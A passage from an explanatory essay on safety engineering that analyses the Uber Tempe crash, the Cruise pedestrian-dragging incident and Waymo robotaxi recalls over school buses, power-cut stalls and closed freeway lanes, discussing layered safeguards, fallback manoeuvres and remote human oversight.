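The last layer was the user, who had to notice the low-battery alert, charge the pump and carry backup supplies. This is harder at night, and the recall notice advised users to charge the pump before going to sleep. The FDA listed 224 reported injuries and no deaths by mid-April. In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations, and acknowledged that some batteries had continued to drain after the first software fix. The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app. The notices do not include the number of pumps that shut down, so it is impossible to tell how often users prevented harm by charging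 in time.

The recall notices also do not describe the company's hazard analysis. Its engineers could have found the path by listing everything that draws power from the pump's battery and asking, for each item, whether anything outside the pump controls it. One remedy would be for the pump to limit the power it uses for communication, much as a partitioned aircraft computer limits each program's share of processor time.

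### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The NTSB's official investigation report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The driving system then repeatedly reclassified her.

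| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
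| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes and that unknown objects would stay still. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crossing only if it had continuously tracked that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. It never predicted that she would cross, even as she walked across the neighbouring lane and into the car's lane.

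Engineers should expect learned perception to classify objects inconsistently. The software was designed to discard an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and so it failed to predict a collision. Those positions would have shown something moving towards the car's path, however the software classified the pedestrian.

#### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her required braking harder than 7 m/s², the most the system could use. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check whether the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator to the delay.

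After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alarm and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, which is much more survivable. But Uber had also capped the increase in braking at 5 m/s² per second, so the system would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With that cap, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the delay, so removing only the delay would have achieved little.

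After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase and let the car brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The company reported no increase in false alarms. However, it had also reduced its maximum testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so false alarms might still have increased at the original speed.

#### The emergency brakes that Uber switched off

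The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to get out of its path. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian protection was supposed to work. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the result. The same car model, travelling at the same speed, either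 avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber had a technical reason to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, but the problem was solvable. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two systems, so Volvo's protection stayed on while Uber's system drove.

#### The operator as the only remaining layer

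With Volvo's braking off and Uber's own emergency braking delayed, safety depended on the operator. According to records, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before it.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and start to respond. This is close to the average takeover time in experiments, although Uber's operators were supposed to keep their hands and feet near the controls. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

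Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat of Uber's self-driving cars and made notes about the system's behaviour. Uber removed this person after installing a tablet that made note-taking easier. This freed staff for more cars, but left the operator without someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded them to watch the road. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. In less than a year, even these few checks caught 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

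The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. But the NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If such distraction is typical, Uber could have expected it in other operators too, and dismissing one person would not have solved the problem.

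A hazard analysis could have found this path to the crash, because Uber already knew its main parts. Operators routinely encountered people crossing away from pedestrian crossings and were trained for it. Uber also knew that Volvo's automatic braking was disabled and that only one person was monitoring the car. Delaying braking, disabling Volvo's system and removing the second employee may each have seemed acceptable as long as another layer covered the risk, but all three relied on the same operator. Only an analysis of the whole car and its crew would have made this clear, and someone would have needed the authority to act on it.

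After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also turned Volvo's automatic braking back on, and the NTSB welcomed all three changes. Like the Therac-25 accidents, the crash supports both using more layers and analysing how they depend on each other.

### Hindsight

Once investigators know how an accident happened, they can easily identify the question that would have exposed the danger, but reviewers beforehand had many other questions to consider. The Inquiry Board noted that reviews of Ariane 5 had dealt with thousands of problems and potential failures, and that design errors like the fatal one are hard to detect. Missing one problem does not show that the reviewers were careless.

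A fairer approach is to consider only what engineers knew before the accident. AECL had listed the wrong beam mode in its fault tree, the Ariane engineers had listed the variable that overflowed, Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS, and Uber had trained its operators for people crossing mid-road. In all four cases, someone had identified the hazard or the weak point but underestimated a cause, overestimated a margin or relied too heavily on another layer. Safety-driven design therefore requires engineers not only to list hazards but also to question the reasons for considering each one under control. Even this approach relies on hindsight, because the engineers' files probably also contain many concerns that never led to an accident.

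Evidence from fixes designed after an accident also needs caution. Uber simulated the crash with its revised software, which identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But its engineers had revised the software after studying this crash, so the simulation shows that they fixed a known problem, not that they would have found it beforehand. Blind comparisons of hazard analysis methods avoid this hindsight bias, but few exist.

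### The accidents that layers prevented

Accident investigations also give a distorted view of how well layers work, because they examine the cases in which the layers failed. Suppose a guard stops 990 of every 1,000 dangerous faults and the other 10 cause accidents. Investigators will find that the guard failed in every accident, as they would if it had never stopped a fault. The share of accidents in which a layer failed therefore does not measure how often it works.

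Choosing a route because an accident happened there has a similar effect. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route in Tempe about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. One death in that distance is more than 100 times the average US rate per mile, but this comparison is unfair because it leaves out all the routes without a death. A proper estimate would use the mileage of Uber's whole test fleet, and it would still be very uncertain because it would be based on one death.

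Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, a probabilistic risk assessment had helped convince decision-makers that the accident could not happen. This does not show how often such assessments are wrong, because the sample leaves out systems that had an assessment and no accident. Accidents can still discredit particular estimates. If AECL's estimate of four in a billion for a wrong mode applied to each treatment, the chance of even one wrong mode in 100,000 treatments would be only about 1 in 2,500. The clinic in Tyler had two such accidents within three weeks.

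Leveson's main success story has the opposite bias, because she chose it for having the best record. The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. The programme bases safety decisions on verifiable evidence and does not allow predicted probabilities. Before it began, the Navy lost an average of one submarine every three years, but it lost no SUBSAFE submarine in the next 54 years. At the old rate, it would have lost about 18, so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, submarines and their missions also changed during those decades.

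Investigators could reduce this bias by studying cases in which a layer prevented harm. The Therac-20's blown fuses were a warning of a fault that could kill patients on a machine without the same protection. But they seemed only a nuisance, and the physicist in Chicago looked for a link to the software only after hearing about the deaths in Tyler.

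## Robotaxi incidents involving fallback manoeuvres and remote staff

Unlike the Uber test car, a driverless taxi has no operator behind the wheel. When its AI controller cannot handle a situation, safety depends on a fallback manoeuvre or on remote staff, and either can make the situation worse. The clearest case is a 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a Cruise taxi carried out its fallback as designed and dragged an injured pedestrian along the road.

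### A pullover with a pedestrian under the car

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash and filed Exponent's review with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The review did not cover safety practice in general, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws safety lessons from it.

On the evening of 2 October, the taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when a traffic light turned green. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at about 19 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled forward about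 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath.

Exponent traced this second movement to three steps:

1. The software detected a collision and used its latest tracking data to work out where on the car it had happened. The woman was low and close to the car, where the lidar could detect only her raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.
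2. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The software treated a side collision as less severe and chose to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic.
3. The taxi was already in the outermost lane. But its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place and moved the car on.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car's brakes and collision detector worked, and its fallback ran as designed.

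A different protective layer ended the manoeuvre. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The taxi's self-monitoring treated the mismatch as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). It was fortunate that the monitoring helped, since it was designed to detect malfunctions, not trapped people. It could do so because it used the wheel sensors and did not depend on the perception system that had lost track of her.

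Remote staff had no chance to prevent the dragging. They connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for them, since it had just hit something that its software treated as a possible person. Waiting ten seconds would probably have been enough, because the staff could see and hear from the video that the taxi had hit a pedestrian.

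Information also took a long time to get from the staff to the people in charge. Cruise first classed the crash as a minor collision, and its crisis team received no clear message about the dragging until 3:45 the next morning. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did.

#### Could the taxi have avoided hitting her?

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed the woman if it had started to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. A controller that reacted only when she landed would therefore have had to brake instantly to avoid her. The taxi sent the brake command about half a second later.

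The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, when the taxi was still roughly 23 metres from where it would hit her. At the taxi's speed then, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 5 metres to stop, plus another 8 if it takes a full second to react. Exponent wrote that the taxi might not have avoided the collision even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, which is hard to reconcile with these distances.

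The taxi's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision. It used them only to check whether either would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the impact either, but would have noticed it and would not have driven on without checking.

#### No manoeuvre is safe everywhere

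The pullover was meant to bring the taxi to a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this term suggests more safety than its definition requires, which is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In this case the taxi should have stayed where it was. But after a collision in the fast lane of a motorway at night, staying put could kill the passengers, and on a level crossing it could be even more dangerous.

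A designer therefore cannot choose one fallback and prove it safe for every setting. Something has to select the right one, which requires accurate information about the surroundings just when a collision may have made that information unreliable. Cruise's selector relied on object tracking that had already lost the pedestrian.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said its new software would have kept the taxi stationary. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) records this statement and closes the inquiry because Cruise had gone out of business. The new software was therefore not in service long enough for anyone to learn whether it stayed still when moving would have been safer.

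Koopman suggests that the designers may have preferred movement because Cruise had faced heavy public criticism for taxis that stopped and blocked traffic. That is a guess about motives, but the two hazards do conflict, and two years later another company's taxis caused trouble in the same city by standing still.

### Stopped taxis in a power cut

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic signals dark. Many Waymo taxis sent remote staff confirmation requests at the same time. Hundreds stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, and the mayor asked for the taxis' removal.

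Remote assistance is a shared resource, and a power cut gives every taxi in the area the same problem at once.

Questions from taxis at dark traffic signals can quickly overload the remote staff. For example, if Waymo's roughly 70 staff on duty each take 30 seconds to answer a question, together they can answer 140 a minute. If 800 taxis each reach a dark signal after every two minutes of driving, and each waits 30 seconds for an answer before crossing, the staff would receive 320 questions a minute.

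The remote staff cannot keep up, so a queue forms. It stops growing once so many taxis are waiting that the rest send only 140 questions a minute. By then, 280 taxis are driving and nearly two thirds of the fleet is standing at junctions, with 70 taxis getting an answer and 450 waiting a little over three minutes each.

If the taxis requested help at only one dark signal in ten, they would send about 39 requests a minute and rarely have to wait. About 20 would be stopped at any moment instead of 520, a 26-fold reduction from a tenfold cut in requests. The real difference could be larger, because a stopped taxi may block others, which then also need help.

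The obvious remedy is to let taxis treat a dark signal as a stop sign and cross without asking remote staff. That shortens the queue, but it also removes a check on the AI controller in an unusual situation. Remote staff could instead give one answer for every taxi at the same junction, which would save time, but a wrong answer would affect all of them. Taxis could also pull over before they ask, if the software can recognise a suitable place.

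A single stopped taxi can do harm too. School Bus Fleet reports that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. In such cases the taxi may have reached its minimal risk condition, but the risk was low only for the taxi and its passengers.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights on an undivided road. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for such a bus on 12 January 2026, then passed it while it was loading students.

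The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The taxi, which had no passengers, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the taxi and one behind it. Nobody was hurt.

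The taxi was in a safe state until the agent intervened. A person is consulted to add a judgement that does not share the software's mistakes, but here the software had stopped correctly and the agent made the mistake. It is not yet known why the agent answered "No". The video might have been unclear or delayed, or other cars passing might have misled the agent. The NTSB has not determined a cause, and its account may change.

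Even a very accurate adviser's answer should not always be final. Suppose the software gives a 90 percent probability that the signals are active, and staff answer such questions correctly 99 percent of the time. If they answer "no", there is still an 8 percent chance that the signals are active. If staff are right 95 percent of the time, the chance is 32 percent. Waiting for the bus to leave takes perhaps a minute, while driving on could kill a child, so the taxi should stay where it is in both cases. It could wait until a second person agrees that the signals are off, or until its own cameras no longer detect the lights.

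Robotaxi companies have told the US Senate that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. This taxi followed advice to drive past a bus, perhaps because doing so did not count as dangerous if nothing was in the way. Outsiders cannot calculate how often such errors happen because the companies refused to disclose how often their staff assist vehicles.

### A recall that did not end the violations

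Waymo's taxis had passed school buses before, for a different reason. On 22 September 2025, a taxi in Atlanta stopped at a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA described the incident in *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025), which opened a federal inquiry into the taxis' behaviour around school buses.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing for 3,067 vehicles, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature that prevents taxis from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting at a school bus as being in the bus's way and drove it on to make room.

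Both parts had sensible purposes. The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, and the new predictions presumably improved driving elsewhere. The hazard came from combining them, as in Leveson's component interaction accidents. An analyst could have found it by asking when making way for a bus would be unsafe, which drivers' handbooks explain.

Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but the update introduced the fault a month later, so it could not have been found during those miles.

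Waymo installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company said it believed its taxis now did better than human drivers around school buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents in all by late January, some of them after the recall.

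Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the district asked Waymo to keep its taxis away during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. He lists other available precautions, such as safety drivers or routes that avoid buses whose positions are already online. He also estimates that the taxis broke the school bus rule perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, which contradicts Waymo's claim. The estimate is rough, and the comparison is difficult because bus cameras record only violations, not how often drivers stop.

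On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March.

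Even if most incidents came after the correction, it may still have reduced their rate, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period afterwards was much longer. If incidents fell from ten a month to three, for example, there would be 20 in the two months before the correction and 27 in the nine months after it. To tell whether the correction worked, NHTSA would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that even the total count is hidden from the public.

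The later incidents show that the correction did not remove the hazard. It changed how the software weighed moving out of the way against staying stopped, so it could not prevent a person's wrong answer from causing a taxi to drive on.

### Closed freeway lanes and a police traffic break

Waymo's taxis also repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. The first recall for this, in June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into construction zones on three days: one in Phoenix on 11 April, five there on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May.

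In Phoenix, the taxis drove past signs that closed the ramps, and in the Bay Area they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software failed to recognise a construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause means that avoiding one hazard could take a taxi into another.

Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when a taxi might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available to taxis that entered a zone, and resumed freeway service on 25 June.

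The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three more taxis entered lanes marked as closed by cones.

At about the same time, a robotaxi tried to pass a police traffic break on a San Francisco freeway, but the police held it back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). In a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake, which leaves an empty stretch of road ahead for clearing debris or reaching a crash.

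California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways from 11 November until the company demonstrates effective corrections. The department called the taxis "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that the entries near the Highway 101 construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo also claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

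Both positions can be correct. A robotaxi can crash less often than a human driver overall and still be dangerous in the few places where people work on foot beside fast traffic, which are the places the state's decision concerns.

Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for places where people direct traffic by hand. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The fault behind the second recall was that taxis did not stay stopped when police signalled them to. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes. The state's restriction was still in force at the end of November.

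### Could a collision guard have prevented these incidents?

A guard that checks whether the taxi's planned path will hit something could have helped in only a few of these incidents.

| Incident | What a collision guard could have done |
|---|---|
| Cruise, first impact | Braked in time, if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision |
| Cruise, dragging | Nothing, if it used the same local model, in which the woman was missing |
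| Power cut | Nothing useful, since its usual response is to stop |
| School buses | Braked only after a child had come into the taxi's path |
| Closed freeway lanes | Braked only for a worker, vehicle or barrier in the way |
| Police traffic break | Kept the taxi from hitting the patrol car, but not from trying to pass it |

Waymo said in its recall filing over taxis passing stopped school buses that no collisions had occurred and that the taxis' systems for detecting and avoiding people remained "fully functional" while they passed. This is a fair reason to think that the risk was lower than with a distracted human driver. However, the law requires drivers to stop because children may run out from where nobody can see them, and even good brakes may not stop a taxi in time.

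Suppose a taxi is passing a bus at 25 mph (40 km/h) when a child hidden 3 metres from its path runs out at 3 m/s, reaching the path one second later. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the taxi needs 13.8 metres and more than two seconds to stop. If it is 10 metres away when the child appears, it cannot stop in time. To stop within one second, it would have to pass the bus at no more than 4.2 m/s (15 km/h). A guard could enforce that limit, but only if its designers had listed hidden children as a hazard. They might then prefer a simpler rule that the taxi must not pass the bus at all.

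On a freeway at 65 mph, a robotaxi needs about 79 metres to stop, and a worker may step out from behind a truck much closer than that. At 25 mph it needs only 13.8 metres, so slowing down in a suspected construction zone, as Waymo's June remedy did, reduces the danger even when the software's detection is uncertain.

Closed lanes and traffic breaks could also mislead a collision guard because both leave an empty road ahead. A guard that measures only the distance to the nearest object would rate an empty closed lane as safer than the busy one beside it. The closed lane is safe for workers because it has no traffic, so a taxi that enters it puts them at risk.

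Engineers could build guards for these rules too, such as one that stops the taxi from passing a bus whose stop arm is out and one that keeps it out of coned-off lanes. But these guards would need to recognise stop arms, cones and police gestures, mostly with the learned perception that Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider assured. They would also need exceptions, because police sometimes direct drivers into a closed lane.

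Some of the information could come from outside the taxi. Road authorities know where closures are planned, and some school districts publish the positions of their buses. A guard that used this data would not have to recognise a cone or a stop arm, and its errors would be unrelated to those of the cameras. It would miss an unplanned closure or a bus that was not transmitting. The surest precaution against those is to keep the taxis away from the places or times in which they have repeatedly failed, as California required and Austin's school district requested.
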